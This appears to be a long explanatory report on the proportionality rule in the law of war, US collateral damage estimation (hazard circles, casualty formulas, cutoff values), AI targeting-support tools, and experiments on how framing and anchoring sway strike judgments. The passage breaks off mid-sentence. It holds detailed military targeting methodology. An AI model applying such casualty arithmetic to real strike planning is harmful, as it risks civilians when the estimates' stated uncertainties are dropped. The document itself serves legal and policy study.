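# AI estimates of civilian harm and the proportionality judgment: how the presentation of a recommendation changes strike decisions

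## The proportionality rule and the ways advice can be framed

Before attacking near civilians, armed forces usually estimate how many civilians the attack will harm, and a commander then has to decide whether the law permits that harm. Some forces now use software for part of the estimate, and the software often supplies a recommendation too. In a hypothetical case, an enemy officer who directs rocket fire is spending the night on the third floor of an apartment building where twenty civilians live. The commander's screen shows the officer's name and location, an estimate that a strike will kill six of the residents, and a recommendation to strike. The commander can approve the strike, refuse it, or send the plan back for a smaller bomb or a different hour.

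Under the proportionality rule, the strike is unlawful if six civilian deaths would be too many for what killing the officer would achieve. That judgment should not depend on whether a program or an analyst made the recommendation, or on whether the screen showed six deaths or fourteen survivors. Researchers have begun to test whether these differences affect people's judgments.

### The text of the rule

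The proportionality rule comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 adds duties, called precautions in attack, for the people who plan or decide on attacks. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. These duties apply even to a strike that would pass the proportionality test. If the commander has a smaller bomb that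 would kill the rocket officer and only two residents, he or she cannot justify using the larger bomb by arguing that six deaths would not have been excessive.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. The rule applies to them through customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states do and accept as binding. The ICRC's study of customary law lists the rule as binding both in wars between states and in wars that involve armed groups, according to Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty military, academic and government experts in Quebec. The disputes are about the rule's wording, not its existence.

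Because the rule refers to "expected" harm, a court must judge a strike by what the commander could foresee from the information reasonably available at the time. If a family moved into the apartment building an hour before the strike and nobody could have known, their deaths do not make the decision unlawful. A commander who expected forty deaths for a trivial gain has broken the rule even if the building turns out to be empty. Commanders are still supposed to learn from earlier strikes. One of the Quebec experts argued that forces should change their forecasts when damage assessments keep showing different results. The law is less settled on indirect effects. *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), an article on explosive weapons in populated areas, describes a growing consensus that reasonably foreseeable indirect effects count, such as a hospital losing its electricity, but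 no agreement on how far ahead a commander must look.

The words "concrete and direct" limit which military advantages count. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty interprets them as requiring an advantage that is substantial and relatively close. The British military manual excludes a "pious hope" that the attack will improve matters in the long run. In the rocket officer's case, fewer rockets next week would count, but a general expectation that the enemy population will lose heart would not. Several states declared on ratification that they would measure the advantage of an attack as a whole. The usual example is the Allied bombing of the Pas de Calais in 1944, which gained little locally but misled the Germans about where the invasion would land. Lawyers still disagree about how large "the whole" may be, and some would include an entire military campaign, which would make "concrete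 and direct" almost meaningless.

The likelihood of success matters too. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) argued that a commander has to weigh a target's value together with the chance of destroying it. On that view, a strike on a building where the officer might be sleeping is worth less than a strike on one where he certainly is.

"Excessive" is the hardest of the three terms, and the treaty neither defines it nor provides a way to weigh lives against advantage. One of the Quebec experts recalled that a Professor Kalshoven had suggested the word at the diplomatic conference, when states were looking for an alternative to "proportionate", and that the delegates kept it without much discussion. An Israeli military manual of 2006 acknowledges that there is no set formula and calls the matter a question of degree. The US Department of Defense's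 law of war manual similarly notes that the comparison is often between unlike quantities.

Military manuals mostly offer easy examples. A Burundian manual lists bombarding a village because of a single sniper as a disproportionate attack. In a Canadian manual, an air strike on an ammunition dump is acceptable even though a farmer is ploughing the field beside it. Cases between these extremes are much harder. The Quebec experts discussed a strike that would kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then the leader of the Islamic State group, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and would damage a nearby school. The expert who raised the scenario thought it had no clear answer. Most of the others were content with that and felt the law could work while leaving practitioners some room for judgment.

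### The reasonable commander

The proportionality rule has no formula, so deciding when a commander has got the answer wrong requires some other standard. The usual one is the "reasonable military commander", proposed in 2000 by a committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor. The committee accepted that commanders with different training, combat experience and national histories would weigh the same strike differently, but it expected many of them to agree when the harm was clearly out of proportion.

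The tribunal's judges gave their own version in 2003, in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general. According to the ICTY's summary, their test was what a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. One incident in the case was the shelling of a football tournament in Sarajevo, where the crowd of about 200 included a significant number of soldiers and numerous children. The majority held that anyone attacking that crowd would clearly expect excessive civilian harm.

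Experts disagree about how objective this standard is. One expert in Gisel considered it inherently subjective, even when the commander is honest and rational. Another replied that the law cannot prescribe a subjective decision and that nobody trains commanders to make one. Several had put the same hypothetical strike to different militaries and received radically different answers. It seems safest to treat reasonableness as a range. Some strikes fall outside it on any view, but two competent officers can disagree about a strike within it without either breaking the law. Criminal liability has a higher threshold, since the statute of the International Criminal Court covers only harm that is "clearly" excessive. What counts as reasonable use of an AI estimate is a separate question.

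International law also uses "proportionality" for a different test, which applies to self-defence between states. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, a state defending itself may take only military measures that are necessary and proportionate to the attack against it. That test governs whether a state may use force and on what overall scale, while the proportionality rule applies to each attack and binds both sides, whoever started the war. A state with a strong claim to self-defence can therefore still violate the rule in a single attack, and comparing the two sides' total deaths does not settle whether a particular strike was lawful.

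### Identifying, estimating, judging

Deciding whether to strike an apartment building involves three steps that people often confuse. Someone identifies the target, someone estimates the civilian harm, and the commander judges whether that harm would be excessive. Any one of these can be wrong even when the other two are right.

Identification comes first because the proportionality judgment depends on it. If the man on the third floor is a teacher with a similar name, there is no military advantage to weigh against the six civilian deaths, and his would be a seventh. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

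The second piece is the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilians and civilian objects that the attack will harm. Technologically advanced forces base it on factors such as the munition, the location, the time and how crowded the area is. Even a very sophisticated estimate covers only the expected harm, not the military advantage. The experts in Gisel stressed that commanders know it is not a proportionality assessment. To make that assessment, the commander has to decide how much weight to give the expected harm and the advantage, and then compare them.

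A recommendation to strike compresses all of this into one line. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* pairs a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the organisation's own observations. Holland Michel warns that a complex system can merge analyses that people used to carry out separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject a finished plan. In an example from the ICRC, a system predicts with 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, then recommends hitting it with long-range artillery. The 85% applies only to the identification. It doesn't account for who lives near the tank or whether their deaths would be excessive, but the user reads it as part of the recommendation. The ICRC holds that only humans can make the legal determination, whatever technical aids they use.

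Casualty thresholds blur the boundary between the estimate and the judgment. Various militaries have standing orders that require higher-level approval for a strike once expected civilian casualties pass a set number. The Quebec experts reported that in recent conflicts this number had fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. The threshold is a policy that determines who decides on the strike. Whether the expected deaths are excessive depends on how much the target matters, so four can be excessive under a threshold of five, and twelve can be lawful.

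### Too much trust, too little trust

A decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker information, forecasts or recommendations but does not itself launch the attack. Its users can make two opposite errors. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, more than the machine's accuracy warrants. For example, an officer who sees no warning about civilians may stop looking for them. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice more readily than its accuracy warrants, or more readily than the same advice from a person.

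Legal writers have mostly worried about the first. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that they often assume, without evidence, that commanders will approve a machine's targets without scrutiny, and that they overlook research in which people facing high-risk decisions are reluctant to rely on machines.

The two errors can occur together because they are defined against different standards. Suppose a system names 100 people as enemy fighters, and 70 of them are. A group of officers approves strikes on 80 of the 100, but approves 90 when told that an analyst made the same list. The officers are averse to the system because they approve fewer names when the list comes from it than when it comes from the analyst. They also trust the system too much, because at least ten of the 80 people they approved as targets are not fighters. A study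 that compares only the two approval rates would detect the aversion but not the excess trust.

Ideally, the officers' reliance would be calibrated, meaning that they would accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Approving exactly 70 would not demonstrate this, since they might have approved the wrong 70. Researchers can measure calibration only where they know the correct answers. They can do so for identification, and for casualty forecasts they can at least compare the forecast with the outcome. For excessiveness, they have no known correct answers outside extreme cases, so an experiment can show that advice changed people's judgments but rarely that it made them worse.

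### Five kinds of framing

Framing is a change in how advice is presented that leaves the facts of the strike the same. For the apartment building, it could take these forms:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Named source | "The AI system recommends a strike." | "The intelligence analyst recommends a strike." |
| Gain or loss wording | "14 of the 20 residents will survive." | "6 of the 20 residents will die." |
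| Number format and thresholds | "Expected civilian deaths: 6." | "Expected civilian deaths: 30% of residents, below the approval limit." |
| Stated confidence | "Target identified." | "Target identified, 85% confidence." |
| Explanation attached | "Strike recommended." | "Strike recommended: phone location and two drone sightings match." |

The expected deaths and the military advantage are the same in both columns, so the commander has no reason under the proportionality rule to approve one version and refuse the other. A commander who does so may still have acted lawfully, because both answers may be reasonable in a close case, but something other than harm and advantage has changed the decision.

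Of the five framings, gain or loss wording comes closest to changing only the presentation, because the reader can get the same information from either version by subtraction. Number formats come nearly as close, provided the commander knows how many people live in the building. A threshold introduces another number, which can influence the commander through what psychologists call anchoring, the effect of one number on a later judgment. Six deaths may look modest beside a limit of ten and grave beside a limit of zero, although neither limit has any bearing on whether six is excessive.

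The other three can give a commander useful information. A commander who knows from experience that the analysts make fewer mistakes than the software has good reason to consider which of them made the recommendation. If the system's confidence figures are accurate, they help the commander judge how likely the strike is to hit its intended target. An explanation may include facts that the bare recommendation left out, so a commander who changes their mind after reading it may be responding sensibly to better evidence. In an experiment by Shereshevsky and two colleagues, participants were more willing to approve a strike on a human intelligence officer's information than on a decision-support system's, but the gap disappeared once they received more detail. The detail may have helped them judge the advice, or it may only have made them more comfortable accepting the machine's advice, and it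 is impossible to tell which from approval rates alone.

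## How expected civilian harm is estimated, by hand and with AI

US analysts estimate civilian harm by a written method that they can work through with printed tables and a calculator. The fullest public account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies across the US armed forces. A newer edition dates from July 2024, but the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still covers the same five levels of analysis. Military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material. The Pentagon dropped the method's casualty threshold in 2018, and some other details have probably changed since the 2015 edition.

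The method starts from five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians or protected buildings within reach of the weapon? Could a different weapon, or a different way of using the same one, spare them and still achieve the aim of the attack? If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack cause? Would that harm be excessive, and does the decision need to go to a higher commander? Analysts work mainly on the questions about reach, alternatives and numbers. Other staff identify the target, and the commander judges whether the harm is excessive.

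### No-strike lists and hazard circles

Long before a strike, each regional command compiles a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other civilian places that its forces may not attack. Every entry must include the place's location, outline and function. A place can lose its protection, for instance if the enemy stores weapons in a school. The regional commander or a delegate may then approve an attack on it.

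No list is complete, so analysts also search imagery around the target. Under the 2015 rules, the imagery should be no more than 90 days old, although the operation's commander could extend the limit to 180 days if intelligence showed no sign of change. With that waiver, a clinic that opened four months ago could be missing from both the list and the imagery.

The analyst then draws a circle around the target, or a band around its outline if it is a building. Its size depends on the collateral effects radius, which covers the reach of the blast or fragments plus an allowance for error. That allowance combines how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint with how far the target may be from its recorded position:

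total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each error is given as the distance that 90% of cases fall within. If 90% of weapons land within 6 metres of the aimpoint, and 90% of recorded positions are within 8 metres of the true position, the total error is 10 metres.

If nothing protected lies inside the circle, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, which assumes a more specific weapon and usually allows a smaller circle.

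| Level | What the analyst assumes | When the estimate is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory | Nothing protected lies where an unprotected person standing in the open would run a 10% risk of serious wounds |
| 2. General analysis | A precision-guided weapon | Same standard, smaller circle |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A particular warhead and fuze | Same standard |
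| 4. Refined analysis | Civilians are indoors, and the warhead usually explodes underground or inside the target | Expected blast damage to nearby buildings stays under a 1% limit |
| 5. Casualty analysis | A particular weapon, plus an estimate of how many people are present | Expected casualties do not exceed the threshold |

Planners can reduce the danger to people nearby in five ways. They can delay the fuze so that the ground or the target building absorbs the fragments, or set the weapon to explode in the air, which spares buildings but exposes anyone outdoors. They can choose the direction of approach, since most fragments fly forward, or shift the aimpoint away from a neighbouring house. They can also account for walls and other buildings that shield civilians. Each of these measures may make the attack less likely to work or more dangerous for the attacker's own forces, and the Joint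 Chiefs expect commanders to weigh those risks too.

Sometimes the best precaution is to use a different aircraft. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, retired brigadier general Houston Cantwell recalls escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan in 2010 when it came under fire from buildings in a town. He and his wingman had 500-pound bombs and the legal authority to drop them, but held off for fear of killing people in nearby houses. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

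A strike that passes at one of the first four levels usually gets no casualty figure. A "low" rating on such a strike means that the risk to nearby people and buildings is below a set standard, not that zero deaths are expected.

### From floor space to a casualty figure

Analysts start counting people when they cannot get everything protected outside the circle. They must also do so for some targets regardless, including buildings with both a military and a civilian use and sites where the enemy is holding human shields. For each affected building or open space, they calculate:

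casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The number of people comes from a table for the country or region, with rows for apartment blocks, schools, restaurants, hospitals, stadiums and other places, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, produces the figures. If intelligence staff have watched a building and know its routine, the analyst can use their number instead.

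The casualty factor is 1 for people in the open and for people in a building that the inner half of the circle reaches. If only the outer half reaches the building, the factor is 0.25, so the analyst counts a quarter of the people in the affected part.

For example, a three-storey apartment building beside the target, 50 feet by 40, has 6,000 square feet of floor. If the outer half of the circle covers half the building, 3,000 square feet are affected. At the table's night-time figure of five people per 1,000 square feet, that area holds 15 people. Multiplying by 0.25 for the outer half of the circle gives an estimate of 3.75 casualties. The analyst adds together the estimates for all the affected buildings and any involuntary human shields, then rounds up to a whole number. The total excludes voluntary human shields because the United States treats them as taking part in the fighting.

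The formula produces an exact number from rough inputs. Analysts estimate the affected share of a building to the nearest 5%. They may draw the circle for the nearest building or the weakest one, and choosing the weakest can produce a higher casualty figure. The formula also combines the dead and the injured, so labeling the result "expected deaths" on a screen changes its meaning. The Joint Chiefs warn that analysts should never present the result as a precise "casualty count", and that commanders must hear about the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

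### The casualty threshold

In the 2015 method, the casualty threshold was the non-combatant casualty cutoff value. The defence secretary or the president set it for each operation, or a regional commander in their absence. If the estimate was at or below the cutoff, the strike was rated "CDE 5 Low" (CDE is collateral damage estimation). If the estimate was above the cutoff at every hour, the strike was rated "CDE 5 High" and needed approval from the defence secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that authority. If only the night estimate was above the cutoff, the analyst added "Day attack only".

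These labels can be misleading, because "low" means only that the expected harm is within the limit. A strike that planners expected to harm 29 civilians was labeled "low" if the cutoff was 30, and one that they expected to harm a single civilian was labeled "high" if the cutoff was zero.

The trade publication Defense Daily traces the casualty limit to the first night of the war in Afghanistan, on 7 October 2001. A drone crew had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in Kandahar, but a military lawyer objected that four people around him might be civilians, and Omar drove away. Peter Gersten, who headed the drone operations cell, says that US Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance. A commander with a limit of six could strike near four bystanders without repeating the argument. The limit in Iraq in 2003 was 30. It was zero for most targets during much of the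 Obama administration, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016.

The Pentagon stopped using cutoff values in 2018 because, according to a spokesman, they were neither effective nor useful. Gersten's experience gives that view some support. As a senior officer in the campaign against the Islamic State group, he sometimes woke the head of Central Command at night to ask for a limit of 15, and each time the general told him to do what he thought best. David Deptula, a retired general who directed the early air operations in Afghanistan, objects to a limit of zero, which he says goes far beyond what the law requires and gives the enemy time to commit atrocities.

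Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the cutoffs because they forced commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that civilian harm falls when the cutoff is low. Gersten's phone calls don't refute either argument, because he called only about strikes he already wanted to make, and nobody counted the strikes that planners never proposed because of the cutoff. However, casualties could also have fallen under low cutoffs because commanders had orders to be more careful in general. Cutoffs were still used elsewhere after the US removed them from its doctrine, and reports from Gaza describe Israeli cutoffs that rose during the war.

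### Where AI enters

Software has handled some of this work for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition of the instruction, authorised two programs for it. Older programs mostly speed up the measuring and arithmetic, while newer AI tools can also supply the facts that go into the calculation. Trainees in 2026 get a one-hour introduction to automation after their exams and can qualify without it.

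The US Air Force, for example, uses Palantir's Target Workbench, a decision-support system for the officers who prepare targets. In June 2025, Palantir demonstrated it along with its Collateral Concern Check, which searches for civilian sites near a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the search always includes the no-strike list. The user decides which other data to add, how far to search and how often to repeat the check. Optional AI tools can scan other sources for signs of civilians, and the user confirms or rejects what they find.

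**Detecting people in imagery.** In the demonstration, the AI tools marked possible civilians, including passersby the user might otherwise have missed. This addresses a weakness of the older method. But a camera above an apartment block doesn't show the people indoors, so an image with no people in it is poor evidence that the building is empty. A user who took such an image as reassurance would be showing automation bias.

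**Inferring occupancy from phones.** Palantir says users could add phone-location data to the search. Marc Garlasco, who worked on US targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, told Defense Daily that his colleagues at the time relied on old census figures, which biased their models from the start. He later worked with a university to use phone data to show when people were in an area. Phone data can reveal an evacuation, which a census cannot, but someone still has to estimate the number of people from the number of phones.

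**Modelling weapon effects.** The standard danger distances already come from weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict thinks AI could better account for local building materials and terrain, and predict how a weapon would damage critical infrastructure. These uses are still proposals, and better modelling of a weapon's effects would not correct a wrong count of the people nearby.

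**Merging databases.** Aid workers, journalists and residents often use PDFs, photographs and social media posts to record where civilians are, but staff can't read it all fast enough to keep up with a bombing campaign. AI can extract and combine this material, including any mistakes in it. If an old database lists a building as a barracks and a recent video shows a playground there, someone has to notice the conflict and decide which source to trust. An outdated record of this kind was involved in the strike on the school in Minab, Iran.

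Under the 2015 method, the commander received a line of codes with the level, the words "low" or "high", the type of weapon, any restrictions and the casualty figure. A language model can turn the same information into a summary paragraph, and the wording then becomes part of the advice. If it writes "about 12 civilians" and leaves out that the figure depends on an unverified evacuation, the commander loses information that the Joint Chiefs require. US forces also lack settled terms for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026) concluded that the Joint Staff's work to standardize them may not achieve what the department intended, although the Joint Staff disagreed.

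### One building, two answers

In another hypothetical case, an enemy unit runs a command post on the ground floor of an apartment block with 60 registered residents. The building has both military and civilian uses, so analysts go straight to the casualty analysis and apply a casualty factor of 1. The circle covers the whole block, and a strike with more than 20 expected casualties needs higher approval.

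Analysts assume that 80% of the residents are at home at night:

60 × 0.80 = 48 people

The night estimate is well over the threshold. If 30% are at home during the day, the daytime estimate is 18, and the commander can approve a strike then without asking anyone.

Now suppose the attacking force has warned the neighbourhood to evacuate, and the command post will move before morning. The estimate depends on how many of the 48 have left:

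- If 75% have left, 12 people remain, and the local commander may decide.
- If 40% have left, 28.8 people remain, which rounds up to 29, and the decision goes to a higher level.

The result changes once 28 of the 48 have gone, or just over 58%. Nothing else about the strike needs to change.

Phone data could produce either figure. Say the system normally detects 24 phones in the building at night, and 18 of them disappear after the warning. The software therefore estimates that 75% of the 48 people in the building have left and 12 remain. In fact, only ten of the 18 phones left with their owners, who took nine children and elderly relatives with them. The other eight ran out of power because the electricity was off. Nineteen people have left, and 29 are still inside.

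A cautious analyst might report that between 40% and 75% of residents have left, giving 12 to 29 casualties. The midpoint of the unrounded range is 20.4, which rounds up to 21, one over the threshold. If the screen shows only 12, 21 or 29, the commander cannot tell that the most important uncertainty is how many residents have left, or that a drone flight or a phone call to a resident might resolve it.

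Whichever figure appears, it decides only who judges the strike, not whether the expected harm is excessive.

### What the estimate leaves out

Misidentification is the largest omission from these estimates. The Joint Chiefs noted in 2015 that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents come from striking the wrong target. If analysts mistake a family's car for a militant's, they can correctly measure the distance to every nearby house and still fail to count the family in the car. Analysts check that someone has identified the target, but they don't repeat the identification.

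The method also leaves out passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as drivers and pedestrians. However, analysts must count a crowd at a football match or parade if intelligence indicates one. This distinction is reasonable when planners work from old photographs, but it becomes harder to defend as live detection improves.

Secondary explosions are another gap, because analysts cannot reliably predict the effects of hitting a hidden weapons store. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed two snipers in a building in west Mosul, Iraq. The bomb had a delayed fuze, which the method treats as a way to reduce harm. By the Pentagon's account in Defense Daily, it set off explosives that Islamic State fighters had planted, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians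 were inside. The investigating officer concluded that the approving officer would have refused the strike if he had known.

The calculation only partly covers later harm from damaged infrastructure. Analysts request separate studies when a strike could release toxic chemicals or break a dam, and they add the casualties estimated in those studies to the total. But the casualty formula has no term for patients who die in a hospital without electricity. Under the 2015 rules, a strike was rated "CDE 5 Low" if the only protected object it would unavoidably damage was a civilian power line.

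Analysts assume that weapons work as designed and that aircrews deliver them as planned. The method doesn't apply to tank guns, or to aircraft cannon and rockets up to 105 millimetres. When a target may soon escape, aircrew or troops near the front can give a quick spoken estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs describe this as a degraded form of the process. The proportionality rule still applies to all these attacks.

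### How accurate the estimates are

To test the method, a military would have to record its estimate before each strike, count the dead and injured afterwards, and compare the two across many strikes. No such comparison appears to be public. Garlasco, who examined NATO targeting in Kabul for the United Nations in 2011, told Defense Daily that in his more than 20 years of work on the subject, the Pentagon had not checked predicted casualties against actual ones. He said NATO forces did investigate strikes on the ground in Afghanistan, but stopped in 2015.

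The Pentagon replied that civilian casualties have too many causes for statistics to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who directed the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the research organisation CNA, disagreed strongly, calling such statistics practical and necessary given the differences he and his colleagues had seen between predicted and actual harm. Lewis has the better argument, because checking a forecast requires only comparing it with a reliable count of the actual harm, even though it may be impossible to work out how many lives a program has saved.

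A 2010 Joint Staff study called for testing the tools against real-world data, and a 2018 follow-on study that Lewis co-wrote repeated the call, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data*. If testing showed that estimates were too low, commanders would learn to use smaller weapons or call off more strikes. If estimates were too high, as Defense Daily also notes, commanders could attack some targets that they now avoid without good reason.

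Strikes that pass at the early levels would be harder to check, because they have no casualty estimate to compare with the actual toll. If such a strike kills three people, the cause might be a bad estimate, a weapon that missed or a risk the attacker had accepted. An investigator would need to look at many similar strikes to tell these causes apart. Counting casualties is also difficult, especially where the attacker has no troops on the ground and must rely on video from above.

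Without these comparisons, nobody outside the military can tell whether an AI estimate improves on the old tables. A program could detect people in test images very well and still forecast casualties poorly, because casualties also depend on who is indoors, what the building is made of and whether the bomb works properly.

### Whether AI can reduce the harm

Lewis was also an early proponent of using AI to protect civilians, and in 2022 he and his CNA colleague Andrew Ilachinski argued that militaries could use it this way. The argument is strongest for tasks that the older method handles poorly. Software can check for people who arrive after the planning photographs were taken, compare a no-strike list with recent reports, and flag a building whose use seems to have changed. It could also help staff compare estimates with outcomes and use the errors to improve later estimates.

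This works only if the commander uses the time that AI saves to look more carefully, rather than to strike more targets. Spink sees a tension between AI's speed and the need to assess thoroughly who is in the area. An anonymous US defence official warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine that using speed as an advantage puts civilians at much higher risk.

Deptula supports the tools but doubts that they address the main obstacle. In Afghanistan, he says, policy restrictions held up strikes more than a lack of intelligence or technology. He also considers the tools unsuitable for a war with China, in which the US might attack thousands of targets a day and the most important ones would be in bunkers far from civilians. The anonymous official was less sure that strikes would avoid civilians, since Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. If Deptula is right about the pace, staff would have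 little time to confirm or reject what the software finds, so human review would be weaker than in a war with fewer strikes.

US forces have begun testing some of these ideas. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes the work of a centre that Congress requires the Pentagon to run. The centre's staff built a layer of civilian information for the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command system, so that planners could see it on the same map as their targets. They also developed an AI assistant that helps staff analyse data about the civilian environment. In an exercise by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, the assistant cut the time that civil affairs staff needed to validate such information by 97%.

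The exercise measured speed, and the report gives no error rate for the assistant's answers, so the results cannot show that the assistant would prevent casualties. Representatives of three other Army corps still asked for access to improved versions. A more useful test would plant errors in the data, such as a school listed under an old name or a record of an evacuation that never happened, and count how many the staff caught with and without the assistant.

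The institutions that could run such tests have shrunk. The centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September. The DoD Inspector General found that by then the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives in its 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, though seven had been mostly complete in February. The Army also stopped funding a platform for storing standardised reports of civilian harm, which had been on schedule for first use in October 2025. The centre has since begun looking for an interim replacement among the department's existing systems.

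## How people judge proportionality without AI

Officers who read the same description of a strike disagree widely about how many civilian deaths the target justifies, even without advice from software. Any study of AI's influence has to start from that disagreement. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues measured it in *Unreliable Protection* (2020), an experiment with 1,483 people. Three of the researchers had already described the design and results in a Hebrew report, *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019).

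The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. About 62% of the officers had combat experience, and 70% of the academics considered themselves qualified to join an official investigation.

### A headquarters and an air base

Each participant read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. After two weeks of fighting, the country has a chance to bomb the invader's military headquarters. In another scenario, the target is a fairly small air base, one of three that the invader uses. Both targets are close to a densely populated area, the opportunity will probably be gone by tomorrow, and the country has no way to gain the same advantage with less harm.

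Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could then allow the attack only if it put no civilians at risk, allow it almost regardless of how many civilians would die, write in the maximum number of deaths they would accept, or say they had no reasoned answer. Academics and officers mostly avoided the two extremes, while the public split fairly evenly among the first three options.

| Group | Headquarters: median maximum (middle half of answers) | Air base: median maximum (middle half of answers) |
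|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

These figures cover only the people who wrote in a number, which for the headquarters meant 66 academics, 99 officers and 196 members of the public. If the attack on the headquarters would kill 200 civilians, at least half of those academics would call that excessive, and at least a quarter would allow it. A few very large answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448 deaths, although their median was 50.

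The experts did respond to the value of the target. When the researchers compared each person's two answers, academics and officers on average accepted significantly more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, but the public did not. The officers showed this difference even though their median was the same for both targets.

Neither academic field nor combat experience explained the disagreement. Nationality explained some of it, since American academics and officers accepted more deaths than their foreign counterparts and disagreed more among themselves. As a working standard, Statman and colleagues required the middle half of a group's answers to span no more than the group's median. With a median of 100, for example, the middle half could run from 50 to 150. This cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but no group met it for either target. Academics from outside the US came closest,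 with a span 1.15 times their median for the headquarters. American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times, which would fail any reasonable cutoff.

The researchers also tested for anchoring by telling some participants that the attack would kill about 30 civilians. They concluded that the number influenced the academics and the public but not the officers. In their regressions, however, the effect was not statistically significant in any of the three groups. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a casualty estimate on a screen would anchor a commander's judgment.

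### Unidentified bystanders

Participants in that experiment knew that the people near the target were civilians, but commanders often don't know who is near a target. *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) reports five studies, with 2,204 participants, on what people assume about an unidentified bystander.

In the basic scenario, a US pilot in Iraq can fire a missile at a farmhouse where an Islamic State (ISIS) chemical weapons maker has joined a second person. The researchers varied who the second person was. When he was an innocent civilian, 24.2% of participants wanted the pilot to fire, compared with 77.9% when he was another ISIS soldier and 58.5% when participants knew nothing about him.

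In the table, *w* and *d* measure effect size. By convention, a *w* of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large, while a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 464 Americans | Varied the bystander's identity | Identity strongly affected approval (*w* = 0.47) |
| 1b | 271 Americans | Repeated the study in 2020 | 49% approved with an unidentified bystander |
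| 1c | 93 Americans | Asked who the unidentified bystander was | Average estimate: 57.6% likely to be ISIS (*d* = 0.32) |
| 2 | 297 Americans | Stated the chance that he was ISIS | Each extra percentage point raised the odds of approval by about 2% |
| 3 | 203 Americans | Compared the ISIS conflict with a fictional war | No significant difference in approval (*w* = 0.11) |
| 4 | 579 Americans | Made him a Swedish or Iraqi reporter, for or against ISIS | Support for ISIS mattered (*w* = 0.48), nationality did not |
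| 5 | 297 Britons | Repeated study 1 | Identity affected approval (*w* = 0.35), and 32.5% approved with an unidentified bystander |

Danielson and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that people tend to treat unidentified bystanders as guilty until proven innocent. The 58.5% approval rate is not far above 51%, the midpoint between the rates for a known civilian and a known soldier, so people who were simply unsure could have produced much of the pattern. In study 3, participants split about evenly on whether the bystander was a combatant. The British participants were no more willing to fire on an unidentified bystander than on an innocent one, and only 37% thought the unidentified bystander belonged to ISIS. They also agreed less with statements such as "In war, everything and anything is fair game", and agreement with these statements predicted support for bombing in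 both countries.

The researchers treat 50% as the unbiased answer, but nobody knows what share of people found in a farmhouse with a weapons maker are fighters. In study 1c, people who favoured firing put the chance that the bystander was ISIS at 71%, compared with 46% among those who opposed it. Those in favour may have approved the strike because they thought he was an enemy, or decided he was an enemy because they wanted the strike to go ahead.

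Even honest uncertainty can reduce the harm that a commander counts. Suppose ten people are in a building beside a command post, and the attackers have identified only four of them, all civilians. Three ways of counting the other six give very different totals:
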